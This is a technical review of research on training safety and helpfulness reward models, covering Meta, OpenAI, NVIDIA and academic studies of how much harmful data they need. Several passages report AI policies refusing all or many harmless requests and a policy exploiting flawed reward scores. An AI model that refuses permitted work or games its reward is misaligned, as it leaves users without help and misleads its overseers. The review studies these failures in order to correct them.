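For Llama 2, the chat model it released in July 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety instead of a single model for both. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared responses from two versions of the model, and graded their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure.

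For the safety data, Meta also recorded which responses were safe. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Only these pairs directly trained the model to score a safe response above a harmful one. Both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, assuming that people would also find the safer response better. This removes some labelling errors, but also the evidence of how often people prefer the unsafe response.

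Meta trained the safety reward model on its own safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10%. Meta found that this 10% especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. This fits the previous section's toy model. When neither response is harmful, the preference depends on the helpfulness weight $a$ and not the harm weight $b$, and $a$ is hard to estimate accurately from data about harm.

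Meta also made use of the strength of each preference, which Anthropic had discarded. It subtracted a number $m$ from the margin inside the loss, with a larger $m$ for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}) - m\right)$$

With $m = 1$, a pair whose scores are one point apart has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores would have without a margin, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta reported that the margin improved the accuracy of its helpfulness model, mostly on pairs with clearly different responses. A margin could also make a reward model put a larger gap between the scores of a death threat and a refusal than between those of a rude remark and a refusal.

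On held-out safety pairs, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The helpfulness model's training mix also included safety pairs, so the small gap doesn't show that safety data are unimportant. On pairs where annotators had graded one response "significantly better", the two models scored 94.3% and 89.9%. The models differed more on helpfulness pairs, where the safety model was right 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

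Meta rewarded the policy with the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and with the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. At that rate, 45% of unsafe answers to untagged prompts would be scored only for helpfulness.

### Labels for type and severity

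Researchers at Peking University recorded the types of harm in responses in more detail. Their public 2024 dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, sorts harmful responses into 19 categories and three severity levels, from minor to severe. The categories cover toxic text, such as insults and discrimination, and harmful assistance, such as help with cybercrime.

The dataset also has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. If a prompt asks for a plan to rob a bank, annotators can label a detailed plan as more helpful and a refusal as less harmful. Annotators who would disagree over a single label can agree on both of these, and the developer decides later how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

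The severity levels show, at least roughly, how much worse one harmful response is than another, which unanimous comparisons can't do.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method that starts from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, none of which included an unsafe request. For prompts that called for a refusal, the researchers used this model to score perfect refusals, flawed refusals and responses with disallowed content. The three sets of scores overlapped and did not separate the best responses from the worst.

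The mathematics of the loss allows this result but doesn't guarantee it. Helpfulness data still had some effect on safety, as a policy trained on this reward model produced less unsafe content than the supervised model it started from. Mu and colleagues suspect that the data reward politeness and that politeness goes along with safety.

Developers supply the missing penalty by adding a second score, computed from written rules. They first decide the right response to each kind of request. In these experiments, the requests concern erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and the right response is a brief refusal, a gentler refusal that acknowledges the user's distress, or an ordinary answer. Requests to classify or summarise harmful text, for example, should get an ordinary answer.

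The researchers break good and bad behaviour down into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of a response. Examples are that the response contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, and that it contains disallowed content. Rules then combine the propositions to define classes of response. When a request calls for a refusal, an ideal response apologises briefly and declines. One that also lectures the user ranks lower, and one that supplies the disallowed content ranks last.

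The grader is a language model that reads the prompt and the response and answers yes or no to each proposition. The method uses the probability of "yes", which is a number between 0 and 1. Mu and colleagues found that models judge narrow questions more accurately than they rate a response against a long list of instructions. They chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it labelled disallowed content with higher precision.

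The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader agreed with those labels 93.6% of the time on average across the propositions, and the smallest agreed 43.8% of the time.

The remaining responses are synthetic. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model without safety training writes four responses of specified quality. A prompt that calls for a refusal gets one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. Automated checks test whether each response has the intended properties, and the model generates a new one if the response fails.

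**Fitted weights.** The final reward adds the rule-based part to the ordinary reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{RM}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a class probability calculated from them, and each $w_i$ is a weight. To fit the weights, the researchers take pairs of synthetic responses and minimise

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\right)$$

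This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a plan for a bank robbery 2 points and a refusal 0. The loss reaches zero once the rules give the refusal 3 points more than the plan, which puts the refusal one point ahead overall.

There are only 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response, so a laptop can fit the weights in a few minutes. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate, which illustrates the earlier point that the number of examples needed depends on how many features carry the harm. Weights set by hand also worked to some degree, but generally led to more over-refusal.

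### Rules against human labels

Mu and colleagues compared three policies. The first was trained only on helpfulness data. The second also used human safety labels for the same 6,700 or so prompts, from annotators with months of experience in similar work. The third used the rules.

| Training | No unsafe content, human evaluation | No needless refusal, human evaluation | No unsafe content, 790 unsafe prompts from real users |
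|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Training with human labels produced the safest policy, but training with rules produced the best balance between safety and willingness to answer. The paper's F1 score, which combines the two into one number, was 97.1 for the rules, 95.8 for helpfulness alone and 91.7 for the human labels. The helpfulness-only policy, trained with no safety data, therefore scored higher than the one trained with human safety labels, even though it gave unsafe responses to about three in ten of the unsafe prompts from real users. Few developers would accept that many unsafe responses in exchange for fewer refusals.

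The last column depends on the same propositions that trained the rule-based policy, which may favour that policy. Llama Guard 2, Meta's guard classifier, provides an outside check and ranks the policies in the same order, rating 85.7%, 98.8% and 95.2% of their responses safe. It finds far fewer unsafe responses from the helpfulness-only policy than the last column shows, so the size of the benefit is less certain than whether there is one.

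The policies also differ in their supervised training, because each safety method supplied its own examples of ideal answers. When the researchers kept the synthetic ideal answers but left the rules out of the reward, safety improved moderately over the helpfulness-only policy, but less than it did with the rules. Some of the gain therefore came from imitating the ideal answers rather than from the reward.

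### A small imbalance in the human data

The policy with human labels in this comparison was a second attempt. The first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and had a perfect safety score. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the data for its reward model.

The researchers traced the failure to the kinds of pairs the annotators had produced. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad answer, so across the safety data, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals nearly as high as helpful answers, and the policy exploited this. The team had asked the annotators for varied responses but had not specified how often to include a refusal.

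To fix the problem, the researchers replaced one of the poorer responses to every safe request with one of about 50 refusals they had written, then retrained. The new policy no longer refused everything. This is closer to a controlled experiment than most recipes are, because only one kind of pair changed. It shows that safety data can dominate a policy's behaviour at a 1% share, and that harmful responses paired with refusals are not enough without needless refusals paired with good answers.

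Annotators also bring in preferences that the developer didn't ask for. In another of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favoured answers to self-harm questions that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. Such problems are easier to correct with rules, because the developer can rewrite a proposition without collecting new labels.

### What OpenAI varied

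Mu and colleagues also tested how the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning affects the results. When they raised the share of safety-related prompts, the policy became safer but refused slightly more harmless requests, and the style of its refusals improved most. When they changed the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for an answer, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Self-harm prompts had been about a quarter as common as prompts that called for an answer. Raising their share improved the style of the gentler refusals without worsening the other safety metrics.

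These runs all used the same reward but varied how often the policy was trained on each kind of request, so the results don't show how many harmful examples a reward model needs. A policy that is rarely trained on dangerous requests gets little benefit from a reward that scores them correctly.

With smaller graders, safety stayed about the same, but the policy refused more harmless requests. Tests of the combined reward before any policy training show why. Even a weak grader could help the reward favour a refusal where one was due, but it took a much better grader to recognise that an alarming request deserved an answer. The researchers counted how often the reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one. For requests that called for a brief refusal, this error rate was 5.2% with the smallest grader and 0.3% with the largest. For requests that called for an answer, it was 32.7% with the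 smallest and 1.5% with the largest.

The researchers also tried cutting the human labels down to the 518 responses that the rule-based method had needed. The resulting policy did slightly worse than the rule-based one on both safety and over-refusal. The researchers suggest that this was too few labels to teach a reward model which requests to refuse. They note that different people labelled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

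### Where the harmful examples went

Rules reduce the number of harmful responses that people have to label, but they don't remove harmful examples from the process. The grader can recognise disallowed content only because it learned what such content looks like in its own training, and its instructions include examples. The researchers corrected the grader's mistakes using the 518 hand-labelled responses, which cover the safety categories. Each of the roughly 2,500 training prompts that called for a brief refusal got a synthetic response with disallowed content. The prompts came from a moderation model, a classifier trained on labelled unsafe text.

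So the requirement has moved from the reward model to the grader and the classifier. This saves developers a lot of annotation work, since Sparrow, an earlier rule-based system from DeepMind, needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. But the risk has moved too. If the grader doesn't recognise some kind of harm, no weight on its answers can penalise that harm, and the automated checks on the synthetic data use the same grader. The method suits harms that a developer can describe in advance and a model can detect in a single response. Dangerous instructions that look like ordinary technical help would be harder to catch.

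### Synthetic pairs in Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA built the safety pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, without asking people to compare responses. For harmful prompts, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was an unsafe model output. For safe prompts, the chosen response was a proper answer and the rejected one was a needless refusal. Five openly available models wrote the candidates, a classifier filtered them for safety, and NVIDIA randomly picked one pair per prompt from those that passed.

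This recipe includes both kinds of pair that the first version of OpenAI's human data had failed to balance. Using five models should also make it harder for the reward model to rely on recognising one model's style. But the label on each pair now depends on the classifier. If the classifier labels subtly dangerous instructions as safe, they can enter the data as the chosen response.

NVIDIA used the pairs, together with human preference data, to train a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a judgment. NVIDIA's model takes a conversation and two responses, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then ranks them.

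### Judging by written criteria

Developers can give a written description of harm to a reward model that can read and reason, but they may still train it on labelled examples. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) give their generative reward models written safety criteria and also train them on 24,885 safety pairs. The pairs come from three sources, and 8,756 of them are from one labelled HH-RLHF, the name of the public release of Anthropic's 2022 data.

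Their criteria require the judge to assess what a response delivers rather than its tone. A refusal that still gives a dangerous method counts as harmful, and refusing a question that sounds alarming but is harmless counts as a failure.

Before presenting their own method, Su and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion adjustable weights, to judge mathematics, then code, then safety, adding one type of data at a time. These figures are average accuracies over four test sets for each subject:

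| Training pairs | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

Among about 49,000 training pairs, those about mathematics improved the model's scores on code and vice versa, but they left it slightly worse at judging safety. Adding the safety pairs raised its safety accuracy by more than 19 percentage points and lowered its mathematics score by 3 points. Mathematics and code are an extreme case, however. Training on ordinary conversations, which rewards politeness, might have improved its safety judgments more.

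The starting model matters too. This one, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning, judged 71.9% of *RewardBench*'s safety pairs correctly before any reward training and 83.9% after training on labelled safety pairs alone. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model of the same size, rose from 82.6% to 92.7%. The chat model was almost as accurate before reward training as the reasoning model was after it, though training still improved it by 10 points.

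Equal numbers of pairs don't give each subject an equal influence on training. Su and colleagues drew equally on the three subjects, but the model wrote much longer critiques of mathematics, so mathematics made up 63% of the text it learned from and safety only 15%. When they weighted the subjects equally, safety accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.6%, and mathematics accuracy hardly changed. A developer who reports only the share of safety pairs in the data may be overstating how much of the training concerned safety.

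In the full method, a specialist model for each subject receives the written criteria and guides the final model, which learns to judge without them. The criteria added 1.7 points to average accuracy across the three subjects, with the largest gain in safety. But the safety specialist had already been trained on the safety pairs, so the experiment shows that criteria help a judge already trained on labelled harm. It doesn't test whether criteria could replace the labels.

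One published example is a question about how to destroy an opponent at chess. A model trained on all three subjects together preferred the response that refused and lectured on sportsmanship, while the model trained by the full method preferred the one that gave chess advice. Both models had trained on the same safety pairs, which included examples of needless refusal. Su and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

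## Experiments that vary the amount and kind of harmful examples

In a controlled experiment, researchers train otherwise identical reward models on different data, so any difference between the models' scores comes from the data. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models this way on HH-RLHF, the public release of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. They used six small language models, three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest of which has 1.7 billion weights. From each, they trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

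### Training on one kind of data or both

The table gives average accuracies on pairs from *RewardBench*, where guessing would score 50%. Do Not Answer is a set of questions that a model should decline.

| Test | Better response | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
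| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

The 18 helpfulness-only models each judged 100 pairs of responses to dangerous requests, and they scored the refusal higher in four of the 1,800 comparisons. The toy model with two weights predicts this result when training leaves the harm weight at zero. Length may also contribute, since refusals tend to be short and labellers of helpfulness data often favour fuller answers.

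The result also bears on the objection that pretraining already supplies a penalty for harm. Pretraining gave these models almost no penalty for harmful assistance, regardless of their size. Even the largest helpfulness-only model never scored the refusal of a dangerous request higher than the harmful response. On offensive requests, the models scored the refusal higher 18.7% of the time. Pretraining or the helpfulness labels may therefore have produced some penalty for abusive language, but it was too weak to decide most pairs.

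Models trained only on harmlessness data failed in the opposite way, scoring a needless refusal above a useful answer in 94% of the safe XSTest pairs. They did nearly perfectly on the four tests that call for refusal, so a developer who used only those tests would miss the problem.

The models trained on both kinds of data were trained on the same harmlessness pairs as the harmlessness-only models, about 42,000, plus about 119,000 helpfulness pairs. Their accuracy on dangerous requests was 54 percentage points lower, and worse than chance. The number of harmful examples can't explain the drop, because it was the same for both. Adding the helpfulness pairs reduced the harmlessness share to about 26%, and at that share a model that can't distinguish the two contexts will favour compliance in both. But these models could partly distinguish them, since they got most of both the unsafe and safe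 XSTest pairs right.

The models learned much more about offensive requests than about dangerous ones, reaching 87.0% accuracy on offensive requests and 41.6% on dangerous ones after the same training. One likely reason is that abuse is easier to recognise from its wording than harmful assistance. But the red teamers may also have asked for abuse more often than for dangerous instructions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which would require training on equal numbers of each kind of request.

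Within the SmolLM2 family, larger models made much better use of the same harmful examples, an effect the averages don't show. When trained on both kinds of data, the model with 135 million weights was right on 15% of the dangerous requests, the 360-million model on 36%, and the 1.7-billion model on 69%. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's data, the same three models trailed the average of the two single-purpose models of their size by 6.1, 4.0 and 1.0 percentage points. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend. From smallest to largest, they were right on 38%, 47% and 44% of the dangerous requests. In both families, the larger models still needed harmful examples in their training data.

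Models trained on both kinds of data also produced smaller margins. Even when they ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-purpose models. A policy trained with a mixed model would therefore get a weaker signal even when the model's judgments were correct.

### How much the mixed models retain

Tanwar and Atanasova wanted to measure how much of what the single-purpose models had learned survived joint training. They define retention as

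$$\text{Retention} = \frac{\left|C_{\text{both}} \cap \left(C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}}\right)\right|}{\left|C_{\text{help}} \cup C_{\text{harm}}\right|}$$

where each $C$ is the set of test items that one of the three models gets right. The denominator counts the items that at least one single-purpose model gets right, and the numerator counts how many of those the mixed model gets right too. Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It was much higher on simple comparisons, such as 0.96 for one set of ordinary instructions and 0.87 for offensive requests, and much lower on tests with deceptive answers, where it fell to about 0.24.

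These averages are weaker evidence of lost knowledge than they seem. Where the two single-purpose models disagree on almost every pair, one of them is right almost every time, so the denominator covers nearly the whole test and retention is close to the mixed model's plain accuracy. Retention is 0.43 on dangerous requests, where accuracy is 42%, and 0.33 on Do Not Answer, where accuracy is 31%. No single score could reproduce both models' behaviour on pairs where they disagree. The measure also counts pairs that a single-purpose model got right by luck as ones the mixed model should have kept.

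### Whether harmlessness data make a model more robust

The harmlessness-only models did better than the helpfulness-only ones on tests of helpfulness with deceptive answers. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training improves robustness to such answers. Their clearest cases come from LLMBar, a test set that pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't. In its adversarial parts, the wrong response is superficially better.

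A simpler explanation is that harmlessness training reversed the preference for helpful-looking answers. A model that reversed every score of the helpfulness-only model would correctly rank exactly the pairs that the helpfulness-only model got wrong, so its accuracy would be 100% minus that model's accuracy. The table includes this figure for comparison.

| Test | Helpfulness data only | The same scores reversed | Harmlessness data only | Both |
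|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 87.4% | 12.6% | 17.8% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 95.6% | 4.4% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, natural | 61.4% | 38.6% | 44.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, answer to a similar request | 23.5% | 76.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, written by hand to mislead | 20.7% | 79.4% | 65.5% | 20.9% |

The harmlessness-only models' scores are quite close to the reversed scores. They average 67% over all four adversarial parts of LLMBar, where the reversed scores would average 73%. The easy AlpacaEval pairs are even stronger evidence against robustness. Each pairs an answer by GPT-4 Turbo with one by Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and the harmlessness-only models scored Alpaca's answer higher 82% of the time. A model that could recognize a polished wrong answer should prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers more often.

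Harmlessness labels may have taught these models to give lower scores to detailed, eager answers in general. This would make them more accurate when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, but less accurate when the right answer is. The models could also have gained some real robustness. On RewardBench 2's test of factual errors, where guessing among four responses would be right 25% of the time, the harmlessness-only models got 33% right and the helpfulness-only models 28%. But the difference is small, and a developer who mixes the two kinds of data wouldn't get the benefit on LLMBar, where the mixed models did as badly as the helpfulness-only ones.

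### Where the two objectives collide

To find out why the two kinds of data interfere, Tanwar and Atanasova compared the neurons, or network units, that respond most strongly to each. For each single-purpose model, they picked the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50% (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with about 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer.

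They then switched off groups of neurons in the mixed models by setting their activations to zero. Switching off the shared neurons lowered average accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons unique to one set lowered either average by about 1 point or less. Part of this difference comes from group size, because two equal sets that overlap by 50% have twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to either one. But the drop in harmlessness accuracy was more than eight times as large for the shared neurons, so size alone is unlikely to explain it.

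Tanwar and Atanasova also tested whether the shared neurons serve both objectives or make them compete, which switching neurons off can't show. They copied activations from a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model into the same neurons of a mixed model. A test scored +1 if the two copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, a difference too small to show much. The evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons therefore comes mostly from eight harmlessness tests.

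Their evidence that a single-purpose model's own neurons suppress the other objective is also weaker than it looks. Switching off those neurons lowered the model's accuracy on its own objective and raised it on the opposite one, but plain damage would have a similar effect. If a model scores almost every dangerous answer above its refusal, noisier scores can only raise its accuracy. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy on safe XSTest prompts rose from 5.8% to 32.8%, and accuracy on the unsafe prompts fell from 98.7% to 71.2%. Both changes move accuracy closer to chance, as do nearly all the others.

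### Changing the share directly

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion weights on mixtures of helpfulness and red-teaming data. The mixtures ranged from 100% helpfulness data to 100% red-teaming data in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons in total, so no model had an advantage from seeing more data. The team tested each reward model on both kinds of comparison and averaged the two accuracies.

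In the larger models, this average changed steeply near the two ends and very little in between. Most of the benefit of red-teaming data therefore seems to have come from the first 10%, about 4,200 comparisons. The same seems true of the first 10% of helpfulness data. In smaller models, the average rose and fell more gradually, with a clearer peak near the middle. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to classify the conversation first and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models would do this better.

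The conflict is specific to these two objectives. When Bai and colleagues mixed their helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Adding a different kind of data needn't cause interference unless its labels reward behavior that the existing labels penalize.

**Weighting the loss.** Because Bai and colleagues had more helpfulness than harmlessness comparisons, they also tried multiplying the loss on the harmlessness comparisons by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Average accuracy was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. Anthropic had collected a little over twice as many helpfulness as harmlessness comparisons before the RLHF policies came into use. If the experiment used those data, a weight of 2 or 3 gave the two kinds about equal influence, and one would expect equal influence to maximise an equally weighted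 average of the two accuracies. A developer who cares more about one kind of error would need a different weight.

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4 percentage points in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter model. Larger reward models were also less sensitive to the proportions in the mixing experiment and in the SmolLM2 results four years later. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. All of Tanwar and Atanasova's models are in the lower part of Anthropic's size range, so their figures probably overstate how much a mixture would hurt a reward model of the size developers now use.

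Most of these experiments change the share and the number of harmful examples together, so it is hard to tell from them how many are enough.

| Comparison | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mixtures | Rise from 0 to 42,000 | Fall from 42,000 to 0 |
| Anthropic's loss weights | Fixed number, each counted up to 10 times | Fixed |
| Harmlessness-only against both (HH-RLHF) | About 42,000 in each case | 0 or about 119,000 |
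| Helpfulness-only against both (HH-RLHF) | 0 or about 42,000 | About 119,000 in each case |

Raising the share of red-teaming pairs in the mixtures from 10% to 20% also doubles their number and removes helpfulness pairs. Changing the loss weights varies the influence of harmful pairs without changing their number, but it doesn't show what happens when there are few of them. A cleaner test would cut the harmlessness pairs from 42,000 to 4,200 and then to 420, raising the weight on each pair tenfold at every step to keep their total influence the same. Any loss of accuracy would then come from having fewer distinct examples.

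Existing scaling results don't answer the question either. Bai and colleagues fit a formula to helpfulness data alone, in which accuracy rises with the logarithms of model size and of the number of comparisons. Scaling was less predictable when they included red-teaming data, and they attributed this to that data coming from a different distribution.

All the comparisons in the table also use Anthropic's 2022 data. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 500 public reward models trained on HH-RLHF, so its peculiarities, such as the shortage of good answers to difficult requests, matter well beyond these experiments. The two objectives might conflict much less in a dataset that paired alarming but harmless requests with useful answers.

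### Ten harmful requests

The detector for unusual requests that Bai and colleagues built shows how much a very small number of harmful examples can add. They took the network's internal activations for each helpfulness prompt and computed the average $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary together. The score of a new prompt with activations $x$ was

$$(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) \;-\; (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

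The first term is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ lies from the average relative to the normal variation in that direction. The second is the same distance computed as if the activations varied independently. Subtracting it leaves the part of the distance that comes from unusual combinations of activations. The difference worked better than the first term alone in every layer of every model tested.

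The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a random red-teaming prompt gets a higher score than a random helpfulness prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. With no harmful examples, the best result was about 0.85, from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model.

They then gave the detector 10 labelled harmful prompts. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its activations, repeating the 10 prompts enough times to balance the helpfulness prompts. The largest model's AUROC rose to 0.94. The smallest model, with 13 million weights, reached 0.86, about the same as the largest model, 4,000 times its size, had scored without any harmful examples.

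Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the pretrained network already separates harmful from ordinary prompts along a few directions, and that training on the labels mainly determines which of those directions the classifier uses. But the two kinds of prompt came from separate crowdwork tasks and may differ in ways unrelated to harm, such as how the workers opened a conversation. Ten examples may also be enough for the classifier to flag a question about robbing a bank but far too few for it to distinguish a disguised plan from a refusal.

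### Harmful examples without ordinary ones

A scorer trained only on harmful conversations can rate even harmless text as harmful. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a model to measure harmfulness automatically. They used Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, which the red teamers had rated from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm), and trained the model to predict this rating directly with a squared-error loss. They also call it a reward model, but its scores therefore had a fixed zero, unlike those of a reward model trained on comparisons.

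Bianchi and colleagues found that their model rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. These included responses to everyday instructions and safe advice, such as reasons to ride a bike instead of driving to reduce pollution. They attribute the error to training the model only on red-teaming questions. In such data, answers that comply with the request are often harmful, so the model could predict the ratings fairly well by treating compliance as a sign of harm.

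They trained a second version with 2,000 ordinary examples, all rated 0, from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. This version gave low harmfulness scores to the everyday answers and the safe advice, and it still ranked their language models in much the same order of safety. The red-teaming dataset has about 39,000 conversations, so if they used all of it, the ordinary examples made up around 5% of the training data. They tried only this number of ordinary examples, and a few hundred might have worked as well.

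The 2,000 examples corrected the same type of error found in the HH-RLHF models, which scored needless refusals above useful answers when trained on harmlessness comparisons alone. In both cases, the harmful examples had taught the model a pattern that held in the training data but not in ordinary requests. A developer can't correct this by adding more harmful examples.

**Counts in supervised training.** Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned language models to imitate good answers, using the same 20,000 ordinary instructions each time and adding between 100 and 2,000 harmful ones paired with safe responses, mostly refusals. Adding as few as 100 made the models' responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. With 2,000, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. This is a rare experiment in which only the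 number of safety examples changes. But the figures don't carry over to reward models, because each example here shows the model exactly what to write, whereas a preference pair shows only which of two responses is better.

The wording of the examples mattered too. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions, such as to write a step-by-step guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. If a change of grammar can weaken what a model learns from a harmful example, counting the examples is of little use unless they also vary in form.

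### Which pairs are worth keeping

The experiments described so far did not distinguish between kinds of harmful pair, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared them in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*. They needed a reward model to judge how safe a chatbot's replies remained during a long automated attack. They started with a version of PKU-SafeRLHF that had more than 300,000 pairs, with each response labeled as safe or unsafe.

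In preliminary tests, adding pairs in which both responses were safe, or both unsafe, made their reward model worse on their own test set. They found that in many of these pairs the two responses differed little in safety, so the labels may have added mostly noise. They kept only the 51,166 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, about a sixth of the dataset. They combined these with 42,393 of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and about 20,000 pairs in which GPT-3.5 had rated one response at least 3 points safer on a 5-point scale.

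The finished reward model, built on Llama-2-7B, correctly ranked 72.5% of Anthropic's held-out harmlessness pairs. Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2 scored 74.7% on the same test. Zhang and colleagues put that model's training data at about a million pairs, while their own model had fewer than 114,000. Both models were trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which makes the small gap less surprising.

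Zhang and colleagues give no figures for the effect of dropping the other pairs, which probably depends on the test. A test that mostly compares safe responses with unsafe ones would favour training on the same contrast. For pairs with two safe responses, however, Meta had found that a small amount of helpfulness data improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also probably kept some comparisons between two unsafe responses, because they left Anthropic's data unfiltered.

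### Finding the pairs that teach safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose pairs by the reward model's internal activations instead of by labels. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs from two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, starting from versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. This network rewrites each activation as a combination of 64 features from a learned set of 16,384. Single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons.

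To find the features related to safety, they added up how strongly each one responded to all the chosen responses, $h^{+}$, and to all the rejected ones, $h^{-}$. They scored the contrast as

$$s = \frac{h^{+}-h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}+C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^{+}+h^{-}$ over all features and keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Suppose $C$ is 100 and a feature's total response is 300 for chosen responses and 100 for rejected ones. Its score is 0.4.

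A large contrast doesn't prove that a feature concerns safety, because chosen and rejected responses may differ in other ways. GPT-4o therefore read examples of text that activated the top features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The 32 features rated 5 were kept. On a separate sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points. The top-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

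These features give every preference pair a safety score, which is high when the chosen response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected response does. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, and in another they deleted the lowest-scoring pairs. They trained new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they also selected pairs either at random or by the size of the reward model's margin.

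Flipping a small fraction of the labels made the new reward models much less accurate on *RewardBench*'s safety pairs but hardly changed their accuracy on its chat pairs. Deleting low-scoring pairs improved their safety accuracy. So a few harmful examples can affect a reward model far more than most of the others, and some make it less accurate on safety. The deleted pairs probably resemble the ones that Zhang and colleagues dropped, in which the two responses were about equally safe or the label was wrong. The flipping experiment doesn't show how many pairs a developer could leave out, however, because flipping a label trains the model toward the opposite preference, which removing the pair would not do.

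Results from this study's unaltered models also suggest that the upside-down preference in the HH-RLHF experiments may not be general. Shi and colleagues trained only on safety-related pairs, yet their models were right on 89% of *RewardBench*'s chat pairs. Those pairs include the easy AlpacaEval set, on which the harmlessness-only models scored 18%. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since 1 billion weights were enough. Shi and colleagues used different data from Tanwar and Atanasova and, unlike them, started from models already trained to follow instructions. Either difference could explain the gap, and training both starting models on both datasets would show which one does.

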